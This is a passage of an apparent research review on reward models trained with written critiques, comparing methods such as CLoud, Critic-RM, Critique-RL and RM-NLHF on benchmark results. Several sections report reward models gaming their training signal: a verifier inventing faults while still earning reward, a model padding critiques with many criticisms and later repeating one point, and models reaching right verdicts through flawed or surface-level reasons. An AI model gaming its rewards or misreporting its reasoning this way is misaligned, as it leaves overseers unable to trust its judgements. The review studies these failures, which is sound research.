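The test has only about 50 questions, so the increase from 50% to 57% is a difference of three or four questions. The larger gain from the expanded notes is harder to attribute to chance, but it is uneven. Accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on long answers and from 70% to 92% on video, but fell from 79% to 71% on short answers. Accuracy on safety questions was 69% even with the annotators' own critiques, the same as with no critique training.

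These results seem to contradict CLoud's. The two reward models are similar in size and both heads were trained on a teacher's critiques, yet Zhang and colleagues' model beat its plain counterpart by 10 points, while the mismatched 8B CLoud model scored a point below its counterpart. But Zhang and colleagues never trained a head on the model's own critiques. Their results show that critique training can help despite the mismatch, but not whether removing the mismatch would have helped more.

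The last row of the table doesn't measure the mismatch on its own either, because its eight extra points combine two effects. With annotated critiques, the head receives the kind of text it was trained on, which should raise accuracy. Those critiques also convey the opinion of the people who ranked the answers, which would raise accuracy even if there were no mismatch.

Seven months later, a team with the same first author got a much worse result from the same design in *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They trained several kinds of reward model on the same set of about 200,000 pairs of answers. This time, GPT-4o wrote the critiques without human notes. On two multimodal benchmarks, the plain reward model scored 70.0 and 75.6, while the critique-writing one scored 60.4 and 62.8.

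The critique-writing model had a large lead only on safety and bias, where it scored 78.5 against 42.9. Critique training may explain little of that lead, since a generative reward model with no training scored 77.6. Zhang and colleagues blame the overall result on the quality of the critiques, and note that human critiques are hard to collect at scale. They built their final model without critiques, partly because a plain reward model takes less compute to run during reinforcement learning.

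The two papers used different starting models, data and benchmarks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using human critiques rather than GPT-4o's. They do show how much the design depends on the source of its critiques. It scored 10 points higher than a plain reward model with one source, but with the other it scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark and 13 lower on the other benchmark.

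### Averaging over several critiques

A model that writes its own critiques can write several for the same answer, score the answer after each one, and average the scores. Ankner and colleagues tried this with up to 16 critiques per answer. Accuracy improved only on RewardBench's Reasoning section, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. In the best-of-N test, averaging over 16 critiques made no difference for either model.

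They then sorted the Reasoning pairs by the number of sentences in the answers, as a rough count of reasoning steps. For the 8B model, only problems with one or two steps benefited consistently. On longer problems, accuracy started to fall once the model averaged more than eight critiques.

Other teams found little or no benefit from averaging scores over several critiques. When Liu and colleagues averaged over eight critiques with their rebuilt CLoud, its overall score rose only from 68.5 to 68.8, as the scores varied little even though the critiques varied a lot. Their own generative reward model, which writes its scores as text, gained 2.7 points from eight samples. In *MM-RLHF*, averaging lowered accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to an occasional inaccurate critique among the samples.

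Averaging removes random error, so it can't do much for a head that gives nearly the same score whatever the critique. It also can't remove an error that all the critiques share. If a model tends to overlook the same faulty step in a long solution, averaging 16 of its critiques won't correct the score. That would fit CLoud's Reasoning results, where averaging helped only with the shortest problems.

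### Training the critique for the score

CLoud learns to write critiques by imitation. Its training does not directly reward a critique for helping the reward head score correctly, and some later work tries to add that reward.

In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) first tested whether written thoughts help a reward model when the model writing them has not been trained for the task. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write thoughts about each answer, then trained a scalar reward model on the answers and thoughts together. The thoughts changed accuracy by less than a point on each of three tests.

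| Reward model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Thoughts from the untrained model | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| Thoughts trained for the score | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

The model in the last row has no separate reward head. After writing its thoughts, it is asked whether the answer is good, and the score is the probability it gives to "Yes". Training makes a thought more likely if it leads to a high score for the preferred answer, and less likely if it leads to a high score for the rejected one. The updates are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Without that weighting, accuracy in mathematics dropped to 62.1, far below that of the model with no thoughts.

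In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a model that keeps its scalar head. They also point out a weakness in CLoud's second stage. CLoud writes and stores its critiques once, but the third stage keeps training the model that wrote them, so the stored critiques gradually diverge from what the model would write. The same applies to Critic-RM, the reward model by Yu and colleagues that learns from filtered critiques of its own. This would be a milder form of critique mismatch. The $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ term in CLoud's loss should limit it by pulling the model back towards its stored critiques. Lee and colleagues don't include a baseline with stored critiques, which would show how much the mismatch hurts performance.

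LatentRM avoids the problem by writing new critiques at every training step. It consists of two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a writer and a scorer. The writer reads all the candidate answers to a prompt together and critiques each in turn. The scorer reads the answers and critiques, then scores each answer. The writer's reward is the log-probability of the correct ranking under these scores.

Suppose the scorer gives the correct order of two answers a probability of 0.82 after reading one critique and 0.60 after reading another. The rewards are the natural logs of these probabilities, −0.20 and −0.51. LatentRM subtracts their average, which leaves about +0.16 and −0.16, so training makes the first critique more likely and the second less likely. In practice, it compares eight critiques at a time. The scorer also trains on the same fresh critiques to give the correct ranking a higher probability,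 and neither part of the training uses text written by a teacher.

Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model from the same starting model and data. They tested each one on PPE Correctness and on RM-Bench, which measures whether a reward model detects small errors and scores responses regardless of style.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | 75.7 | 65.8 |
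| Generative | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Writer and scorer with separate goals | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 72.1 |

In the third model, the writer is rewarded for ranking the answers correctly with its own scores, whether or not its critique helps the scorer. LatentRM beats this model by only 1.1 and 0.2 points, and each model was trained only once, so the shared goal may not matter much. LatentRM's lead of 6 to 7 points over the plain model is more convincing, but the plain model scored each answer separately while the others saw all the candidates side by side, so some of the gain may come from that comparison rather than the critiques. The plain model was well ahead on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, with 64.1 against 55.4.

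Unlike Ankner and colleagues, Lee and colleagues used their reward models to train policies, with 100 steps of GRPO each. A stronger Qwen model judged the results, with a correction for length. The LatentRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the plain model's policy and 56.9% against the starting policy. This suggests that training on the plain model's scores made the policy slightly worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation. The LatentRM policy won 51.5% of comparisons against the generative model's policy and 52.0% against the separate-goals model's policy, but with about 1,000 comparisons, these small leads could be due to chance.

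All of these models take much longer to score an answer than a plain reward model. The critiques that Ankner and colleagues print are roughly 250 words long, and the model generates them token by token, whereas a plain reward model reads the answer once. Scoring 100,000 answers during reinforcement learning would mean generating about 25 million words of critique. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to judge a pair of answers with its first token and to reason at length only when its confidence is low, which reduced token use by 22.5%.

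## Wrong critiques, and training without a stronger teacher

Reward models that learn from a teacher's critiques also learn its mistakes. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by deliberately adding mistakes to good critiques. Trained annotators critiqued model-written video captions, and a model rewrote each caption to follow the critique. Cen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the captions, the critiques, and labels marking the rewritten caption as the better one. They repeated the training with several worse sets of critiques and tested how often the model scored the better caption higher, where guessing would give 50%.

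| Critiques used in training | Better caption scored higher |
|---|---|
| Human, checked by a second person | 89.8% |
| Human, before the second check | 73.1% |
| Human, with the suggested fixes removed | 67.2% |
| Human, with a needed correction left out | 56.6% |
| Human, with a false point put in | 47.1% |
| Written by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.0% |
| Written by Gemini-2.5-Pro without seeing the video | 44.5% |

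False points in the critiques did more harm than omissions. These tests are harsh, because almost every damaged critique contained an error, whereas a real teacher makes errors in only some. Oddly, accuracy fell to chance even though the model still had labels to learn from. This could be because the damaged critiques also spoiled the rewritten captions, making some of the labels wrong.

### What goes wrong in a teacher's text

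Earlier critics invented faults too, including CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to critique code. The researchers tested it on programs in which contractors had planted bugs, so they knew what a good critique should find. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also produced many more false alarms and trivial complaints than the contractors did. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between the two would lead to the best policy.

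Newer critics have the same problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded only the accuracy of the score, so the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof even if it invented the flaws it listed. They then trained a second model to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and added its rating to the reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, with no change in the accuracy of its scores. These quality ratings came from the same model used for the reward, so the real improvement may be smaller.

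A critique that invents a fault can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer model that rejected 17, the correct answer to a problem about counting circles. The reviewer cited the nine-point circle, a construction from triangle geometry, to argue that the number must be smaller, and the answering model changed its answer to 7.

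Other critics miss most of the faults. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own steps. After supervised fine-tuning, the model recognised 98.8% of correct answers but only 11.4% of wrong ones. It rejected just 4% of answers, although 27% were wrong. These figures imply that about 75% of its verdicts were still right, because most answers were correct, so overall accuracy can hide the fact that a critic approves almost everything. Rewarding accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps that the model caught from 32% to 57%.

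Faults are harder to find in better answers. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested critics on nine kinds of task and found that they wrote worse critiques of good answers than of poor ones. Critiques may therefore get worse during policy training as the answers improve.

Some critiques are wrong, and others are too generic to be useful. For *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), one researcher checked 25 model-written critiques of plans for tables that compare papers. Six gave generic advice that ignored the papers or the table's purpose, five contained faulty reasoning, and five contained factual errors. Praise can be generic too. The weakest reviewer in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* often restated a solution in polished language and declared it correct without checking it. The researchers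 chose these examples for clarity, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Tastes that teacher and student share

A teacher model can also pass its preferences on to a student, and a judge with the same preferences won't detect them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate students on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other.

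Their leakage score measures how much better students do when their own teacher is the judge. If each of two students won 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score would be 20%. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the students were copies of Mistral-7B and 27.9% when they were copies of Qwen-2.5-14B. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. That could mean that neither teacher favoured its own student, or that the two teachers have similar preferences, which this measure can't detect.

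Much of the leakage comes from surface features. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. Using a different judge from the same family doesn't solve the problem, since the score was still 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges.

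Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the teacher's preferences between answers instead of from answers the teacher wrote. Reward models trained on preference labels are closer to this case. A critique contains the teacher's prose as well as its preference, so it might pass on more of the teacher's taste than a label does. Li and colleagues didn't test critiques.

Evaluations of critiques can have the same problem. For *CRITICEVAL*, GPT-4-turbo drafted reference critiques, human experts corrected them, and GPT-4 graded other critiques against them. On a 10-point scale that fixed the references at 8, GPT-4-turbo's critiques of single answers scored 7.84 and Claude-instant-1's scored 5.88. The gap was probably wider because GPT-4-turbo had drafted the references and was related to the judge, though it may well have been the best critic tested.

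### The limit set by the teacher

A stronger teacher makes fewer mistakes, but the best available model has no stronger teacher. Yu and colleagues point out that methods that depend on one therefore can't improve frontier models. In the captioning study, for example, the student trained on Gemini-2.5-Pro's critiques picked the better caption 62.0% of the time, the same rate as Gemini when it judged the captions directly. With critiques from trained people, the same student reached 89.8%.

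A reward model can sometimes outperform its teacher. In the six-teacher comparison, one that also had human labels did so on trick questions. People can also act as teachers, but only where they judge better than models do. In 2024, CriticGPT was already finding more planted bugs than paid reviewers did.

### Critic-RM: filtering a model's own critiques

Yu and colleagues designed the reward model Critic-RM to learn without a stronger teacher. They start from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and ordinary preference pairs, and build the training data in three steps.

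1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. Yu and colleagues average the scores for each answer and keep a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average. If the preferred answer averages 7.2 and the rejected one 6.1, the pair stays. If the order is reversed, they drop the pair.
3. The same model then improves the remaining critiques. In one version it combines the ten critiques into summaries, which should drop complaints that only one of them makes. In the other it rates each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two.

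The filter works on averages, so some critiques that favour the wrong answer can get through. The third step is meant to remove them, but it relies on the same model that wrote the critiques to judge them.

Like CLoud, Critic-RM has one output layer for text and another for the score, and it trains on the same two kinds of loss: $\ell_r$ for scoring an answer with its critique, and $\ell_c$ for writing critiques. CLoud keeps their weights fixed, but Critic-RM changes them during training:

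$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\lambda(t)\,\ell_c+\big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\ell_r$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the training step $t$, where $T$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data:

$$\lambda(t)=\begin{cases}1 & 0<t\le T\\[2pt] 1-0.9\,\dfrac{t-T}{T} & T<t\le 2T\end{cases}$$

The model learns only to write critiques in the first pass. In the second, the weight on critiques falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 while the weight on scoring rises from 0 to 0.9. Training the model to score for only one pass limits overfitting.

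Yu and colleagues derive the two losses by treating the critique as a hidden step between the answer and the score. They can't add up the probabilities of all possible critiques, so they use a standard bound that splits the task in two. The model must rank the answers correctly given a critique, and its critiques must stay close to those of an ideal critic. Since no ideal critic is available, they use the filtered critiques instead.

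The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models trained on the same preference pairs.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summaries | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, best two critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

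The paper's headline relative gain of 3.7% to 7.3% combines two comparisons. The gain over the plain reward model is 3.7% to 4.7%, or 3.2 to 4.1 points. The larger gains are over Llama-3.1-405B used as a judge, which was not trained on these pairs.

More than half of the gain over the plain model comes from the Safety section. The instructions for writing safety critiques include the rule that the better answer should refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, which is close to what that section tests. A plain reward model has to learn this rule from the labels. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from the instructions, so the gains of 1 to 5 points on Chat Hard and Reasoning are better evidence for the method itself.

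Critic-RM also did better than the plain model on data unlike its training set, scoring 73.0 to 74.7 against 70.1 on CrossEval, a test of reasoning, coding, English and tool use. Its critiques improved too. CriticBench tests whether a critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. The F1 score there, which balances false alarms against misses, rose from 80.8 for the original Llama model to about 88. Llama-3.1-405B, the kind of larger model that other methods would have used as a teacher, scored slightly lower, at 87.0.

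Yu and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. Accuracy fell when they kept the weight constant, trained on scores before critiques, or skipped refining the critiques. Leaving out the filter also lowered accuracy, most of all on Chat Hard. A third pass through the data did not help.

Critic-RM therefore does not need a stronger teacher, but it still needs labels. Most of these come from people, though some of the mathematics labels come from checking final answers. The filter compares the model's scores with the labels, so without them training would have to use unfiltered critiques.

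Even with labels, the filter discards every pair on which the model's average judgement is wrong. Some of these pairs are probably mislabelled, but others are the ones the model could have learned most from. The filter also creates a mild critique mismatch, because the model learns to score from critiques that mostly agree with the label but also writes misguided ones when it is used. Yu and colleagues tested only one starting model and a single round of training, so it isn't known whether repeating the process would correct these errors or reinforce them.

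### Critique-RL: rewarding a critic for results

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the teacher and the preference labels with an automatic check of final answers. The critic reads a second model's solution to a mathematics problem, judges whether it is correct, and suggests changes. The second model, which stays fixed, then revises the solution. The critic first learns from critiques written by another model in the same Qwen2.5 family, filtered by whether the revision was correct, and then trains by reinforcement learning.

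The obvious approach is to reward the critic when the revised answer is correct. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already done this for code with a method named CTRL, which runs the revised program to see whether it works. But Xi and colleagues found that rewarding only the revision made their critic too cautious. The critic stopped the second model from spoiling correct answers, but didn't help it fix many more wrong ones. They then tried a reward of 1.0 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for leaving a correct one correct. The critic now fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more correct ones. In both cases, it got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other.

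Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. In the second, it receives 1 if the revision is correct, plus a smaller bonus if its verdict is correct. With a bonus of 0.2, a critic that rejects a wrong answer receives 1.2 if the revision is correct and 0.2 if it isn't. If it approves a wrong answer that stays wrong, it receives 0. A KL penalty also keeps the critic close to its first-stage version.

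The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on three mathematics tests, with Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point for both models.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

Training the answering model directly on the automatic check, without a critic, gave only 49.8% on MATH. Critique-RL needs three outputs per problem (an answer, a critique and a revision), but even a majority vote over three answers from the directly trained model reached just 52.4%. Training a critic therefore seems to be a better use of the same check. The first stage matters less than one would expect from the two-stage design, since leaving it out lowered the 3B version's MATH score by only one point.

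A weaker critic can help a stronger model slightly. The test most relevant to training without a stronger teacher paired the 7B critic with a much stronger answering model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The answering model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH-500 and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that wasn't part of the training.

Its verdicts on TheoremQA were also poor. The critic that was only fine-tuned gave the right verdict on 23.0% of answers, about what approving every answer would score. Critique-RL raised this to 46.6%, but rejecting every answer would have scored about 79%. The trained critic must therefore have approved at least 40% of the wrong answers. Training a critic against a check on one set of problems doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts on another.

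Many tasks have no answer to check. For one of these, news summarization, Xi and colleagues used an existing 8B reward model instead. The critic learned to predict this model's scores to within about 1 point on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.8 before training. The revised summaries scored 20.8 on the reward model's scale, against 19.9 with an untrained critic and 19.7 for the originals. But the same reward model provided the training signal and measured the result. If it overrates certain summaries, the critic would learn to recommend them and the score would still rise. Without checkable answers, Critique-RL again depends on a judge model and its biases.

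### When models make the labels

Proofs are harder to check than final answers, so Shao and colleagues started with human labels. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs to train the first verifier, then rated the verifier's analyses to train a second model that checks those analyses. The verifier then served as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took longer to label by hand.

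Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling of proofs. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a new proof, and further checks test whether the faults they list are real. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass these checks, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

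The results are the best evidence here that a model can improve without a stronger teacher. With a lot of computation per problem, the trained model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier used to train the model.

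The procedure still needs expert labels to start. It also labels a proof correct when no analysis finds an error in it, so if every analysis misses an error, the next verifier trains on a false label. Adding more analyses reduces this risk only if they don't all miss the same errors.

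## Using human critiques to grade a reward model's reasons

Most chatbot answers have no final number or proof to check, so developers usually reward a generative reward model only for verdicts that match preference labels. A model that picks at random between two answers gets that reward half the time. When people have also explained their preferences, developers can reward the model's reasons too.

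### Right verdicts with flawed reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a length limit of 100 and a mention of playing a game in advance. Human annotators preferred answer B because answer A never named the product, broke the length limit and used hashtags, although B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also picked B, but it praised B's emoji, labelled options and heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of either answer. The larger o3 also picked B and gave three of the four human reasons.

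In the January 2026 paper that also contains the French Revolution example, Wang and colleagues measured how often models pick the right answer for poor reasons. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. When RM-R1, a 7B reward model, reached the right verdict, its critique was flawed 44% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. On mathematics problems, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, since it is hard to get the right number by chance. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

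These rates depend heavily on the measure. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found flawed reasons behind only 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on the same dataset. In that study, Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments into one reference critique, then judged whether a model's critique covered the reference's decisive points. Gemini 3 Pro itself had the lowest rate, 5.6%, perhaps partly because it was comparing its critiques with references it had written. Both measures can also count a sound reason as flawed if no annotator mentioned it. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models on one measure than for estimating how often a model reasons badly.

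Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. For the 8B version, that share fell by about one percentage point. Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted individual reasons by type and found that one-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 18% to 62% of reasons. A model gets no extra reward for checking the details of both answers if it can reach the same verdict from surface features.

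*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a reward model that gives the right verdict with poor reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals, which these results don't address.

### The human critiques in HelpSteer3

The human critiques in all this work come mainly from HelpSteer3, an open dataset of human preferences between model answers. It covers general conversation, code, science and engineering, and languages other than English. Several annotators compare two answers to each prompt, comment on each answer and explain their preference. Wang and colleagues trained on 36,255 of these pairs. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, used 12,000, about half of them general conversation.

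In one of the conversations, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer said that Geoffrey Howe, not Hurd, may have said he was "mesmerized" by her, which would have been a metaphor. The second didn't recognise the name Hurd, listed the offices Howe had held and said that no source supported the hypnosis story. Two of the three annotators objected that nobody could find a source for the "mesmerized" remark. The third complained that the first answer hadn't pointed out the wrong name, although it had.

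Human critiques contain errors too, and annotators don't always mention the same faults. Their comments are too loosely written for a program to compare directly with a model's critique, so every method here uses a language model to interpret them.

### Matching the core arguments

Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF, short for reward modeling from natural language human feedback. To choose a way of grading critiques, they labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then tested how often different automatic graders agreed with these labels.

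| Grading model | Judges the critique directly | Compares it with all human arguments | Compares it with core human arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

Without a human critique, the two smaller models did no better than chance. With one, even GPT-4o mini was right about three-quarters of the time. The sample is small, so each critique changes accuracy by two percentage points, but these gaps are large. RM-NLHF uses GPT-5 mini with core arguments because it is much cheaper than Gemini. That setup misgraded one in seven critiques in this sample.

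A core argument is one strong enough to justify the choice by itself. GPT-5 mini counts the core arguments in the human critique ($N_{\text{ref}}$), those in the reward model's critique ($N_{\text{gen}}$) and the matches between them ($TP$). A match must make the same point about the same answer, so praise for A's detail doesn't match praise for B's. The similarity score is then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{N_{\text{gen}}+N_{\text{ref}}}$$

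The process reward is 1 if this score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the human critique names a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts as a reference argument. A reward model's critique that names the error and adds one other argument scores 0.67 and passes. If it adds two, it scores exactly 0.5 and fails, even if both are true, so the rule favours critiques that add little beyond the fatal error.

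An earlier version of the method measured only how many of the human arguments a critique covered. The reward model learned to list a huge number of criticisms, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores. With the $F_1$ score, long training runs produced critiques that repeated a single point. Wang and colleagues then told the grader to give zero to any critique that repeats itself.

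The full reward combines the critique's grade with the verdict:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and all four critiques in a GRPO group reach the right verdict but only one matches the human critique. A verdict-only reward gives all four a 1, so their advantages are all 0 and training doesn't favor any of them. The combined reward gives 1.5 to the matching critique and 1.0 to the other three, which GRPO converts to advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58.

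A critique with a wrong verdict gets no credit for its reasons. Such critiques are nearly always flawed anyway, so this rule rarely withholds deserved credit. When Wang and colleagues dropped the rule, critique quality stopped improving or declined late in training.

### Predicting the grade with MetaRM

Most preference datasets have no human critiques. In the main RM-NLHF run, only 22% of the 164,000 training pairs had them. Wang and colleagues first tried simply using the process reward for pairs with critiques and a verdict-only reward for the rest. This did worse than using the verdict-only reward for every pair, and they attribute the result to a conflict between the two kinds of reward.

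MetaRM predicts the missing grades. It is a copy of the reward model that outputs a number instead of text. It takes the prompt, both answers and a critique as input, and learns to predict the combined reward from the pairs that have human critiques. On the remaining pairs, the reward for a critique with a correct verdict is either 1 or MetaRM's prediction, whichever is larger.

MetaRM starts by learning from critiques that the reward model wrote before its own training. As the reward model trains, it starts writing different critiques, and MetaRM has to grade text unlike anything it has seen. The problem resembles policy drift, except that here the critiques change and the answers stay the same. At each training step, RM-NLHF therefore does the following:

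1. The reward model writes eight new critiques for each pair in the batch.
2. GPT-5 mini grades those that have a human critique to compare with.
3. MetaRM trains on these grades, then predicts the grades of the rest.
4. The reward model trains on all the resulting rewards.

Annotators don't have to write new critiques each time the reward model does. Their comments are about the two answers, which don't change, so the same comments can be used to grade any number of the model's critiques of that pair.

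A MetaRM that was fixed after its initial training graded about as accurately as the updated one at first, but got steadily worse as the reward model trained. The effect on the reward model was modest. In an ablation with two starting models, adding a fixed MetaRM to the simple mixture of rewards raised average accuracy by 1.5 and 1.1 points, and updating it added another 0.6 and 0.8. Updating it too aggressively removed most of the gain. The simple mixture is a weak baseline because it had done worse than verdict-only training.

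The same ablation tested whether MetaRM could replace the verdict reward on pairs without human critiques. This worked slightly better than the full method for the Qwen-based reward model, but it cut the Llama-based model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52% to 36%. The labels therefore still seem necessary as a safeguard.

### How much RM-NLHF gains

Wang and colleagues tested 7B reward models on seven benchmarks. They report an average of 64.8 for the full method, but that average excludes one benchmark on which the model did poorly. The table averages all seven benchmarks for every version.

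| 7B reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 |
| Verdict-only reward | 61.6 |
| Process reward even when the verdict is wrong | 62.8 |
| MetaRM also trained on pairs without human critiques | 63.3 |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 |

The process reward therefore added 1.9 points, not the 3.2 that the published averages imply, and accuracy rose on every benchmark. The correction also removes most of the evidence for another of the paper's conclusions, that MetaRM works better when it learns only from HelpSteer3. That advantage falls from 1.5 points to 0.1.

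Plain scalar reward models still did better at this size, with three 8B models averaging between 65.7 and 68.7. The 32B version of RM-NLHF averaged 73.0, slightly above a 70B scalar model at 71.8. Two other 32B generative reward models built on the same starting model averaged about 70, but they also used different training data, so this comparison doesn't show that human critiques caused the difference.

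The gains were larger when the reward models chose or trained on new answers. A 7B policy solved 77% of the problems in HumanEval+, a coding test, when it gave one answer per problem. When a reward model picked the best of eight answers, the score was 75% with the verdict-only model and 86% with RM-NLHF. The gap between the two reward models was much smaller on mathematics, at 67.6% against 66.0%.

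Wang and colleagues also trained the same policy with each reward model for 100 GRPO steps. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four judge models. All four judges favoured it, but the margin ranged from about 5 points with Qwen3-Max to 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. The training prompts came from HelpSteer3, the same dataset used to train the reward models, so this test doesn't show how the reward models would do on unfamiliar requests.

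Grading the critiques made each training step take 26% longer for the 7B reward model and 17% longer for the 32B one, even though much of the grading ran in parallel. Developers also have to pay for GPT-5 mini.

### Stricter rewards in RC-GRPO and R-Align

RM-NLHF still gives a reward of 1 to a right verdict with bad reasons. Two methods from February 2026 make the whole reward depend on the reasons.

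Wang, Liu and colleagues use GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments into a list of specific faults, leaving out praise and vague remarks. The reward model lists its reasons, starting with the most important, and a second language model matches each reason to at most one fault on the annotators' list. The score is average precision, a measure used for search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of the model's list. If the annotators' list has four faults and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is $(1+2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the third and fourth reasons match instead, it is $(1/3+2/4)/4$, or about 0.21.

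The reward is this score if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. *EnGRICH* later named the method RC-GRPO, where RC stands for rationale consistency. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

On two benchmarks, the method raised a 14B reward model's average accuracy from 76.8% with verdict-only training to 82.9%, and a 30B model's from 80.3% to 84.6%. A policy trained with the 30B model scored 69% on a creative-writing test, while one trained with the verdict-only version scored 62%.

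RC-GRPO also led the reward model to give more of the reasons that people gave. Before training, the model gave 25% of the human reasons on HelpSteer3. Verdict-only training lowered this to 21%, while RC-GRPO raised it to 37%. On creative writing, with different annotators, RC-GRPO raised the figure only from 24% to 25%, though verdict-only training lowered it to 17%. RC-GRPO seems to keep a model from losing its ability to give human-like reasons, but much of the improvement is specific to the kind of data the model trained on.

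The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would give the same reasons for the same choice.

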